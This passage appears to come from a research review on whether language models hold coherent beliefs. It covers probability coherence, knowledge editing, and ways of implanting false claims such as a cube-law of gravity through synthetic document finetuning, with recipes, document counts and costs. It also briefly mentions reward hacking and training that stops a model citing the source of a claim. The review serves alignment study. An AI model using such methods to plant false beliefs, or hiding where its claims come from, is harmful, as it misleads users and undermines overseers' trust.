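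Suppose a model believes that Oslo is in Norway and does not reject eight other statements, including "Oslo is in Sweden". If the belief stays above the threshold with seven of them but falls below it with the one about Sweden, γ is 7/8.

The study tested 12 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs, and word definitions. The table gives the median across the models for each subject. The third column shows how much of the variation in stability the researchers could predict from a belief's support alone.

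| Subject | Average stability | Variation predicted by support alone | Distance from coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.88 | 46% | 0.015 |
| Medical uses | 0.71 | 39% | 0.052 |
| Word definitions | 0.74 | 47% | 0.062 |

The last column shows how far the measured probabilities were from being consistent with each other. In the logic the researchers used, "Given x, P" counts as true only if P is true and x is not false, so it can never be more probable than P alone. For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all such rules exactly. But the typical adjustment needed to satisfy them was small, from 1.5 percentage points for cities to 6.2 for definitions.

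More than half of the variation in stability did not depend on how strongly a model supported the belief by itself. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models. Of the correlations between pairs of models, 99% were positive, though moderate, with medians of 0.23 to 0.31. Dies and colleagues caution that this does not prove the models connect their beliefs in similar ways. All the models received the same statements and the same kind of probe, so the wording or the measurement could have produced the pattern.

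The researchers then tested whether less stable beliefs changed more easily in conversation. They paired beliefs with similar support but different stability, challenged the model three times about each, and recorded how much the probability of its original answer changed. The less stable beliefs changed more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the differences were small, and in 24 of the 36 the margin of error included zero. Part of the change may also have been deference, because the challenges came from a user who disagreed.

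Stability is a poor guide to whether a belief is connected to other beliefs. Anyone who understands where countries are should stop believing that Oslo is in Norway if they suppose it is in Sweden, yet this sensible response lowers the belief's stability score. An isolated sentence that nothing could affect would score a perfect 1. Dies and colleagues similarly note that a wrong judgement that resists all counterevidence would be very stable.

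Doubt about an irrelevant statement can lower the score too. Suppose the support for P is 0.9 and there is a 30% chance that some unrelated x is false. By the logic above, the support for "Given x, P" should be about 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which might be below the threshold. A better test of relational structure would separate relevant suppositions from irrelevant ones, because support for a connected belief should change only with the relevant ones.

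### Agreement between conversations and within one

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested coherence more strictly. They asked three models for the probabilities of future events and checked whether the answers followed three rules. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 100%, a narrower event should never be more probable than a broader one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. They used ten sets of questions for each rule.

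When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. The table shows some answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a given date? | 35% | Will China not do so? | 88% |
| Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbass by a given date? | 60% | At least 75%? | 80% |
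| Will a conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

Someone who bet according to the answers about Taiwan would pay 35 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a blockade happens and 88 cents for one worth a dollar if it does not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses 23 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the answers should be consistent even when the questions are asked in separate conversations, because they concern the same set of possible events. The same holds for the steps of an inference. A model that is 80% sure who sings a song, and 50% sure who that singer's mother is, should be 40% sure of both, even if three different users each ask one of the questions.

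When the researchers asked the related questions one after another in a single conversation, the violations fell to three of the 30 sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one for Gemma 4 31B. They also fell for the older Qwen 2.5 32B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no common representation that persists between conversations.

The first part of this conclusion is better supported than the second. The study counted any difference as a violation, so giving 50% to a Democratic victory and 55% to anyone else winning counted the same as the much larger mismatch over Taiwan. The researchers also allowed some randomness in the answers, so a model with a settled but rough estimate might give 30% one time and 35% the next. Two supposedly equivalent questions were about whether courts would "block" or "strike down" certain rules, but a court can block a rule temporarily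 without striking it down.

This helps explain why Smolin and Wilder found that one number could account for 16 answers, while Filbry and colleagues found widespread conflict. Smolin and Wilder allowed for noise and mainly tested whether models were more likely to act when their belief was higher. A model that always overstated one version of a question by ten points would pass this test but break the rules of probability. Their models also received detailed evidence about each case and reasoned in writing before answering, while the models answering the forecasting questions received no evidence and were asked for only a number.

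The agreement within a conversation is weak evidence of an underlying belief, because the model could see its earlier answers. After it gave a 35% chance of a blockade, it only had to subtract from 100 to get the chance of no blockade. A model with only fragmented knowledge could do the same. Wu and colleagues, who describe a model as a mixture of views, could instead explain the agreement by saying that each conversation settles on one view.

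In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw a conversation produce this kind of agreement. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers kept in context. The average probabilities of the options drifted for about the first five answers, then levelled off. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers put five independently drawn answers in the prompt at the start. They suggest that the earlier answers act as a summary of the model's uncertainty. If so, part of the model's apparent steadiness comes from the text in its context.

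A model's answers can be consistent even when they don't follow from anything fixed. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game in which a model secretly chooses something and answers yes-or-no questions about it. Suppose the model starts with a horse and truthfully answers that it is a mammal and eats grass. It could then switch to a cow without contradicting those answers, and the game would still look consistent to the user.

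### Whether larger models are more coherent

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how models revise probabilities when they receive evidence. Bayes' theorem says how large the revision should be. For two possibilities c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x,

expected change = ln [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed change = ln [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − ln [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

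In one of their examples, a speaker's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". Suppose a model considers the two authors equally likely at first, and considers the remark three times as likely from someone who favours Austen as from someone who favours Shakespeare. The odds should then move to three to one for Austen, raising the log odds by ln 3, or 1.10. If the odds move only to three to two, the log odds rise by 0.41, about 37% of the expected change.

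The researchers computed each probability in a separate run, so the model could not adjust an answer to match its earlier ones. They repeated this for 6,460 combinations from ten categories. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed changes. The update gradient compares the sizes of those changes. A perfect model would score 1 on both measures. The table compares the smallest and largest models they report for each family.

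| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Update gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.0 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient correlated strongly with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). But every model changed its probabilities too little. The coefficient does not measure this, so a model that always changed its probabilities by a third of the right amount would still score a perfect 1. Even in the largest models, about a quarter of the changes went in the wrong direction.

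The study covered only base models, which have had no post-training, with up to about 15 billion parameters. Imran and colleagues note that an earlier study found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, possibly because it measured the size of the errors rather than a correlation. Smolin and Wilder's results support a link between capability and coherence in much newer models. Dies and colleagues found no consistent effect of size on stability, but this does not directly contradict that link, since a connected belief should sometimes change.

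Written reasoning can matter more than model size. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B the properties of four invented proteins and the result of one measurement, and asked which protein had been measured. The correct probabilities for the two leading candidates were 97% and 3%. The model gave 64% and 36% when it answered without reasoning, but calculated the correct probabilities exactly when it reasoned first. The prompt contained all the necessary numbers both times, so the improvement came from working through them.

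Reasoning makes connected misconceptions harder to identify. A model that reasons from a false claim may derive several false consequences while answering, which makes an isolated error look like part of a connected misconception. It may also detect a conflict with other information it has learned and drop the claim.

### False beliefs and their consequences

The most direct evidence of a coherent misconception would be a model accepting both a false claim and the false consequences that follow from it. Researchers have studied links between a model's beliefs, though mostly without focusing on errors. *BeliefBank* (2021) specified constraints between statements, such as one implying another, and penalized a model's answers for each constraint they broke. It scored consistency separately from accuracy, so a set of false answers could be fully consistent. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*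 (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) graphed how a model's beliefs depended on one another and concluded that models had belief-like qualities "to only a limited extent".

A model may not accept the rules a researcher uses to judge whether its answers are consistent. For example, a model that believes red enrages bulls might also believe that matadors provoke them mainly by shouting, so it would have no reason to expect fewer charges at a green cape. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) therefore asks the model about the rules as well as the statements. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) counts only cases where the model accepts both A and the rule that A implies B, then checks whether it also accepts B. Among the Claude models tested, larger ones tended to be somewhat more accurate and more coherent, but the older Claude 1.2 did best on both.

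Accuracy and coherence went together, which reveals a weakness of testing with true statements. A model that has stored A, the rule and B as three separate facts will pass without drawing any inference. If it judges 95% of such statements correctly, it will accept B about 95% of the time whether or not its beliefs are connected. False beliefs make a better test, because a model that has picked up a false A in isolation is not especially likely to get B wrong too.

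The test would start with false claims that a model repeats in many wordings. In a separate conversation for each claim, the researcher would ask whether the model accepts that the claim implies a particular consequence, for example that if red enrages bulls, a green cape will provoke fewer charges. In a third conversation, the researcher would ask about the green cape without mentioning red. The consequence has to be false, and it should rarely appear in print, because otherwise the model may have learned it separately from the same kind of text as the original claim. Comparing answers with and without written reasoning could also help show whether the model is working out the consequence on the spot.

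The result also needs a baseline, because models generally tend to say yes. Suppose a model accepts the false consequence for 28 of 40 false claims that it believes (70%), and for 20 of 40 similar claims that it rejects (50%). Only the difference of 20 percentage points would suggest a connection, and even that could arise because the model knows less about the subjects on which it is wrong.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Smolin and Wilder compare statements with decisions but not with consequences, and the main results of Dies and colleagues do not separate true beliefs from false ones. The test in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* comes closest, since it can include any A that a model accepts, true or false. But if the model is usually right, a single score for all its beliefs would mostly reflect the true ones. The test also relies on answers to questions, which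 the paper calls a narrow window into a model's beliefs. Researchers also rarely know how a model would have answered questions about a falsehood's consequences if it had not picked up that falsehood in pretraining. If they implant a false claim themselves, they can ask those questions before and after.

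## Whether editing or training changes a belief or only the answer

Knowledge editing, changing a trained model so that it treats a chosen claim as true or false, allows such a before-and-after comparison. If the edit created a belief in the operational sense, the model should act on the claim across many tasks. If it changed only an answer, the claim should appear in answers to direct questions but rarely elsewhere.

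### Rewriting one stored fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. They added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one internal state at a time to its original value. Restoring the state at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the middle layers, which processes each token separately.

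Meng and colleagues treat this part of a layer as a lookup table. A matrix W takes a key k, the pattern of activations that a name produces, and returns a value v, which carries information about the thing named. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), can move the Space Needle to Paris in three steps:

1. Find the key k* by running the model on the tower's name after 50 short random openings and averaging the activations.
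2. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" but otherwise changes its description of the Space Needle as little as possible.
3. Change the matrix so that k* returns v*.

The third step uses the formula

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which keys are common, so that the change disturbs other stored facts as little as possible. The added matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this form to identify the edited layer.

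Suppose C has no effect, the tower's key is (1, 0), and the matrix returns (1, 0), the value for Seattle. To make it return (0, 1), the value for Paris, Λ must be (−1, 1). For any other key, the output changes by Λ times that key's overlap with (1, 0). The key (0, 1) has no overlap, so its output stays the same, while the output for (0.6, 0.8) changes by 60% of Λ.

After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a test of 10,000 facts. But the formula also explains how an edit can change an answer without changing what follows from it. Suppose an edit changes the Space Needle's city. A question that names the Space Needle produces the edited key. A question about which tower Seattle built for the 1962 World's Fair produces keys for Seattle and the fair, which the edit barely affects, so the model may still answer "the Space Needle". The model may also have learned separately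 that the tower overlooks Elliott Bay, and the edit need not alter that.

### Consequences that an edit leaves behind

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called such consequences of an edit ripple effects. Moving Rome to France would have many, because the Colosseum would then be in France too, and people in Rome would presumably speak French. Giving a musician another sibling would have far fewer.

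Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 edits and tests facts up to two steps away from each one. One edit inserts the false claim that Nicholas Carminowe is a sibling of the musician Prince. If the model has absorbed the claim, some of its other answers should change and others should stay the same, as follows.

| Question after the edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | They include Prince |
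| What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | They include Carminowe's profession |
| Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | They include Carminowe |
| Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | They include Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
| Is Tyka Nelson a sibling of Prince? | Yes, as before |
| Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

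To answer the question about Paisley Park Records, the model has to recall that Prince founded the label, which it learned in pretraining, and then retrieve the edited list of his siblings. Since the question doesn't name Prince, an edit tied to his name may have no effect.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the chosen fact but did poorly on most tests of its consequences. Larger models handled the consequences better. Editing facts about well-known subjects produced more logical errors, probably because the models had learned more facts that the new claim contradicted.

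Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the three methods, though it still left many errors. This suggests that the edits caused part of the problem, because the models could draw more of the inferences when the fact was in the prompt. But some failures may have had another cause, since models from that period sometimes failed two-step questions even about unedited facts, such as who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is. Editing methods have improved since 2023, but researchers were still working on the problem in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

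### Implanting a claim with documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on thousands of machine-written documents that all take a chosen claim for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and direct editing. They implanted 24 false claims, at four levels of plausibility, one at a time in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
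|---|---|---|
| Egregious: contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance |
| Subtle: a technical falsehood that sounds plausible | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

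For each claim, the researchers prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. The description included supporting evidence and possible implications. They then used three methods to implant it:

- For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, a more recent method of the same family as ROME that makes many edits at once. They turned each clause of the description into a separate edit.
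- For SDF, a language model listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, thought of ideas for each type, and wrote and revised the documents. Llama then trained on 40,000 of them, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents for one claim cost about $80.

The study measures belief depth, which is how closely an implanted claim resembles ordinary knowledge in how the model uses it, how well it holds up when challenged, and how the model represents it internally.

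### Whether models used the claims

One false claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether a model used this claim, the researchers asked it for smart oven code, safety advice for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of bakeries' maintenance budgets, which depend on how quickly ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

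Prompting and SDF usually led the model to use the implanted claim, though less often for egregious claims in practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly did not. The model also used claims implanted by SDF when answering questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English. These results show that the claims applied in a wide range of contexts (contextuality).

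The SDF results are weaker evidence of relational structure, because the training documents could state many of a claim's consequences outright. One claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to estimate the tuition revenue of university programmes combining psychology and finance, the SDF model cited the invented research from its training documents as a reason for demand. It estimated $66 million, while the prompted and edited models both estimated about $23 million. But it assumed that there were 14 programmes with 68 students each, and derived neither number from the claim. The model brought up the claim in a distant context, but did not clearly infer anything from it.

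The results for events after the cutoff also deserve less weight. The real events were surprising, so the false versions were often more plausible to the untrained model.

### Whether the claims survived a challenge

After implanting the false claim that Kansas voters had passed the amendment by 52% to 48%, the researchers told each model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. The SDF model still said the amendment had passed. The prompted model now said it had failed, as would be expected if it had only been following instructions. The model edited with AlphaEdit also said it had failed, which is consistent with that method's poor results elsewhere.

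In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. SDF models usually kept all but the most implausible claims, while prompted models often gave theirs up. In the published debate about Kansas, however, the second model's arguments were poor. They included the objection that such a narrow vote could hardly have changed the law at once, but not the fact that voters had rejected the amendment.

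Evidence had more effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth, SDF models abandoned many of the false claims. A search that returned the false account had a similar effect on the untrained model, even though it had learned the truth. A detailed source in the conversation therefore strongly influenced both kinds of model, whatever they had learned before.

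Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing, and encouraged it to look for contradictions while reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position on a claim during reasoning in at most 10% of cases. By contrast, GPT-5.2's mistakes about a falling pendulum disappeared when it reasoned before answering. One would expect a settled false belief to survive reasoning, but Slocum and colleagues add that models may not have learned to use reasoning to question their own knowledge.

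### Whether the claims looked true inside the model

The researchers trained a truth probe on ordinary statements and applied it to the implanted claims. After prompting or SDF, the probe generally classified the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. Prompting did well on this test even though the model abandoned the prompted claims when challenged, so a good result on the test does not by itself establish a deep belief.

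In a harder test, the researchers looked for any direction in the activations that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics that they had not trained the model on. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

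Detecting a claim this way does not prove that the model disbelieved it. The probe relied on features for false statements and hypothetical situations, but also on features for things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often, and the probe may partly have been detecting that wording.

SDF worked best on false claims to which the model already gave a relatively high probability. The probability the model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question before training predicted about 60% of the variation in success between claims on most measures.

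### Why varied documents succeed where single edits fail

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the same description. Paraphrases changed the model's answers to direct questions about as well as varied documents did, but they were much worse at getting it to use the claim in other tasks. Variety therefore seems necessary for a change that extends beyond answers to direct questions.

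The likely explanation lies in how training reduces the loss. If every document has nearly the same wording, the model can predict them by learning that wording. But if the claim appears as the premise of a news report, an exam question and a repair manual, a change that helps in all of these contexts lowers the loss more than one tied to a single phrase. The documents also have to be consistent. When the researchers revised a set of poor documents, making them more consistent with the description or having them state the claim more directly substantially increased the model's acceptance of the claim. Making them more realistic had much less effect.

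The effect also depended on the number of documents, typically appearing between 2,000 and 10,000. Additional documents helped most with egregious claims, such as the claim that programmers widely use a comment reading "ignore below" to make reviewers skip code. With the same amount of training, acceptance fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

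AlphaEdit, by contrast, did not improve with more edits. It links a subject to a new object, but the subject's activations also carry information about the words before it. With a long sentence, the edit may therefore attach the new fact to that whole context, while a sentence that is too short leaves the new fact unconnected to the rest of the story.

The small size of a direct edit is probably not the main reason it fails. The researchers repeated SDF with a rank-one change, the same mathematical form as a ROME edit. One pass through the documents worked poorly, but ten passes produced strong acceptance. The comparison is imperfect because rank-one training usually changes many matrices, while ROME changes only one.

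The models' acceptance of a claim also did not seem to depend on how credible the documents were. Citing famous people and institutions had the same effect as citing invented ones. A notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to implant a falsehood reduced acceptance only for egregious claims. By contrast, training on conversations that told the model to pretend the claim was true changed its answers only when that instruction was present.

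*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as useful because it helps developers find flaws in training tasks. A model reward-hacks when it exploits such flaws to score well. The aim was to stop a model that learned to reward-hack from also misbehaving more generally, but the documents did not prevent the broader misbehaviour. An implanted claim may therefore fail to control how a model generalises from later training.

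### A false law of gravity

The gravity claim shows most clearly how a model can accept a falsehood in one setting and reject it in another. The implanted version of Newton's law had the cube of the distance in place of the square:

F = Gm₁m₂/r³

In one experiment, researchers used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to train a model on a false law of gravity, in which doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The model then used this formula in physics problems, and the false law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed it a text containing the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false.

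The same request to find a mistake often failed with more plausible claims, so the request alone does not explain this effect. The Kansas model, for example, raised a confused objection about the resulting abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. In another test, models saw the true and false accounts side by side and had to say which was more likely. For egregious claims, SDF models did not reliably choose the false account, even though the question did not suggest which account contained an error. Training had evidently left the model's knowledge of Newton's law available for some tasks.

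By the operational definition, the model did not have a single belief about gravity, because no single state predicted its behaviour in both kinds of task. It applied the false law widely, but whether it did so depended on whether it was solving a problem or checking a text, a difference that has no bearing on gravity. David Lewis's idea of compartments describes this pattern well. The false inverse-cube law and the true inverse-square law are in separate compartments, and the type of request determines which one the model uses.

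The model may instead have represented the true law throughout and given the false one because its training rewarded that. Slocum and colleagues tested for pretence with situations where a false answer would cause real harm. Models only told to pretend often dropped the false claim, while SDF models kept it. However, they report this difference for the subtle claims and the events before the cutoff, so it does not settle the gravity case.

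Orbits would be a better test of whether the false law was connected to other ideas. Gravity supplies the force mv²/r that keeps a planet in a circular orbit, so under the false law the planet's speed is proportional to 1/r and its orbital period to r². Under Newton's law, the period is proportional to r^1.5. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so if the Earth's year stayed the same, the false law would make Jupiter's about 27 Earth years (5.2²) instead of 12. A slight disturbance could also send a planet spiralling towards the Sun or away from it.

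Slocum and colleagues recognised that such consequences leave a choice open, since either the Earth's year changes or some other invented mechanism preserves it. They wrote detailed descriptions partly to resolve such questions. This makes the implanted account more coherent, but the researchers may have worked out the consequences for the model. Asking the model for Jupiter's year, after checking that no document mentioned it, would show whether it could derive a consequence for itself.

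### Accepting claims from a prompt

SDF requires a new round of training for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to accept any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about many false claims, putting the relevant claim in the tag before each document, and tested it on claims that were not in the training documents. Most of their results come from Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

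A model can act on a claim in its prompt without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger therefore defined the belief rate as the share of answers that acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source in either the answer or the written reasoning. On simple questions about claims not seen in training, the rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 claims, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1.

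The unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which made the test easier. On 50 false claims from two public datasets, including RippleEdits, the share of answers that acted on the claim without citing the prompt rose from about 0.16 after training on 100 claims to about 0.6 after training on 4,000.

The trained model accepted false claims less firmly when users objected. In one test, a user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources contradicted its answer. The trained model kept the false claim more often than the original model, but less often than models trained with SDF on that one claim. It also did worse than those models on questions that assumed the truth.

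The internal evidence looked stronger. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make more likely. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model processed an answer. In the original model, these words appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false claim. In the trained model, they appeared no more often when the claim in the tag was false than when it was true.

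This suggests that the model was not marking the claim as false while repeating it. But the claim may still have lacked support from the model's other knowledge, which could explain why the model abandoned it more easily under pressure. Training also reduced the signs of falsity for false statements outside the tag, so the model may have become somewhat less likely to mark anything as false.

Sutradhar and Roger also found that ordinary SDF on a single claim made models much worse at telling real things from fictional ones when asked about 24 of each. Some of the belief depth that SDF produces may therefore come from a general tendency to treat invented things as real. This tendency cannot explain all of that depth, because the lens still showed signs of falsity when an SDF model processed false claims it had not been trained on.

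The model trained on the tag sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer. To discourage this, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt. The belief rate rose further and matched that of SDF on some tests. But they warn that this trained the model directly on the behaviour they were using to measure belief. The model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the claim any more firmly.

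Even before this step, the measure was imperfect. In one published answer that counted as belief, the model's reasoning dated Python's creation to 2015 "as per the given account". The question had used similar words, so the judge may not have treated this as a reference to the prompt. After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the false claims about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of answers, so most of its apparent belief was a habit of following the tag.

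### What models learn from students' algebra errors

A misconception can also be a faulty procedure, such as a wrong way of solving equations. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on errors that earlier researchers had observed in students. Their software, MalAlgoLib, generates linear equations of 16 types and solves each one step by step, either correctly or with one of 20 errors.

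One error is to multiply only the first term in a bracket. For example, 10x = 2(3x + 4) correctly expands to 10x = 6x + 8, which gives x = 2. A student with this misconception writes 10x = 6x + 4 and gets x = 1.

The researchers trained three small models, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, until each solved at least 90% of the equations correctly. They then trained each model on between 100 and 3,200 worked examples of a single error and tested it on new equations. With enough examples, the models reproduced many of the errors over 90% of the time. Memorised answers would not have been enough to do this on new equations, so the models had learned a procedure.

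But the models' correct reasoning deteriorated, even on types of equation where the error could not arise. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models applied the faulty rule too widely. That explanation is less certain than the decline itself, because the accuracy score for those equations records only whether an answer was right. The models might have made the trained error in another form, or made other mistakes because the new training had disrupted what they knew.

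Adding correct examples largely solved the problem. One correct example for every four erroneous ones could be enough for a model to limit the error to the intended equations and solve others correctly. Models trained on false claims also needed other examples to learn where the new material did not apply. Without ordinary web pages in the training mix, SDF models mentioned their implanted claims in unrelated conversations. When Sutradhar and Roger trained a model only on documents, it stated many of the false claims even without the tag.

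By contrast, models trained on ten algebra errors at once, with 100 to 800 examples of each, learned to reproduce the errors while their accuracy on correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that comparing several errors helped the models distinguish wrong steps from right ones. The models had to either solve an equation correctly or reproduce a student's error, depending on which they were asked to do, so the result is better evidence that a model can learn what mistakes people make than that it can hold ten misconceptions.

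The worked steps were essential. When the training data contained only the final wrong answers, the models reproduced the intended error less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples, and for several errors less than 1% of the time. One possible reason is that a wrong answer such as x = 1 does not show which step caused it. But the models also had to answer without writing out any steps, so some failures may have come from the difficulty of doing the algebra all at once. Testing how well the same models learned correct solutions from final answers alone would separate the two explanations.

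## Whether corrective training removes an old error or suppresses it

Most of these experiments taught a model something false, but developers usually want a model to stop stating a falsehood it has already learned. When corrective training works, the true claim may have replaced the false one, or the model may still contain the false claim but state the true one in most contexts. Psychologists have tried to tell these outcomes apart in people who learned science at school.

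### Old ideas in people who know the science

In 2012, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel of Occidental College in Los Angeles published an experiment on 150 undergraduates, who judged 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. The statements came from ten subjects, including astronomy, genetics and mechanics. Intuition and science agree on half of the statements and conflict on the other half. *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011), which reports an earlier run with 65 students, gives these examples from mechanics:

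| | True according to science | False according to science |
|---|---|---|
| True according to intuition | A moving bullet loses speed | A moving bullet loses force |
| False according to intuition | A moving bullet loses height | A moving bullet loses weight |

The statement about force expresses the impetus theory. If learning Newton's laws erased that idea, students who know the laws should judge this statement as easily as the one about speed.

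In Shtulman and Valcarcel's 2012 study, students took almost half a second longer on average to judge statements on which intuition and science conflict, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. Bonar's *science fact or fiction*, a college news item, adds that the students were slower and less accurate on these statements in all ten subjects. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that scientific knowledge suppresses earlier intuitions but does not replace them.

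Low accuracy alone would not support this conclusion. In the earlier run, students judged about 84% of the agreeing statements correctly and 63% of the conflicting ones. In mechanics the figures were 78% and 50%, and guessing would also produce 50%. Many of these students had probably never accepted the Newtonian account, so they had no newer belief that could suppress the old one. Response times for correct answers are more informative. They showed a statistically significant delay in mechanics, though many of those correct answers could have been lucky guesses.

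The delay does not seem to fade with age. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the same statements to 104 people aged 18 to 22 and 48 people aged 50 to 87. The groups were about equally accurate, but the delay was 0.36 seconds for the younger group and 0.69 seconds for the older one. The older group included ten science professors, whose delay was 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.72 seconds for non-professors. This difference was not statistically significant, but ten professors are too few to rule out that expertise shortens the delay by a third.

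The closest human counterpart to corrective training is an experiment by Shtulman and Young (2024), reported in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*. They had 138 undergraduates judge statements about life and matter, then gave each student a seven-minute tutorial on one of the two subjects. The tutorial on life, for example, explained that all living things need energy and nutrients, and that not everything that moves by itself is alive. The students then judged statements about things that had not appeared in the first round.

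Accuracy on counterintuitive statements in the subject the tutorial covered rose from 81% to 92%. The delay fell from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but it fell about equally in the other subject, so practice with the task probably explains the change. Shtulman and Young infer that learners add a second way of thinking about a subject and must then choose between the two. Because the second round immediately followed the tutorial, the experiment does not show whether students later returned to their old answers.

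### Whether slower answers show that the old idea survives

Students may be slow because they learned the counterintuitive facts less well, or because the statements are harder. Comparing 1/13 with 1/30 takes more thought than comparing 12/13 with 1/13, even for someone who has never had a misconception about fractions. In the 2011 results, fractions had the longest delay of the ten subjects.

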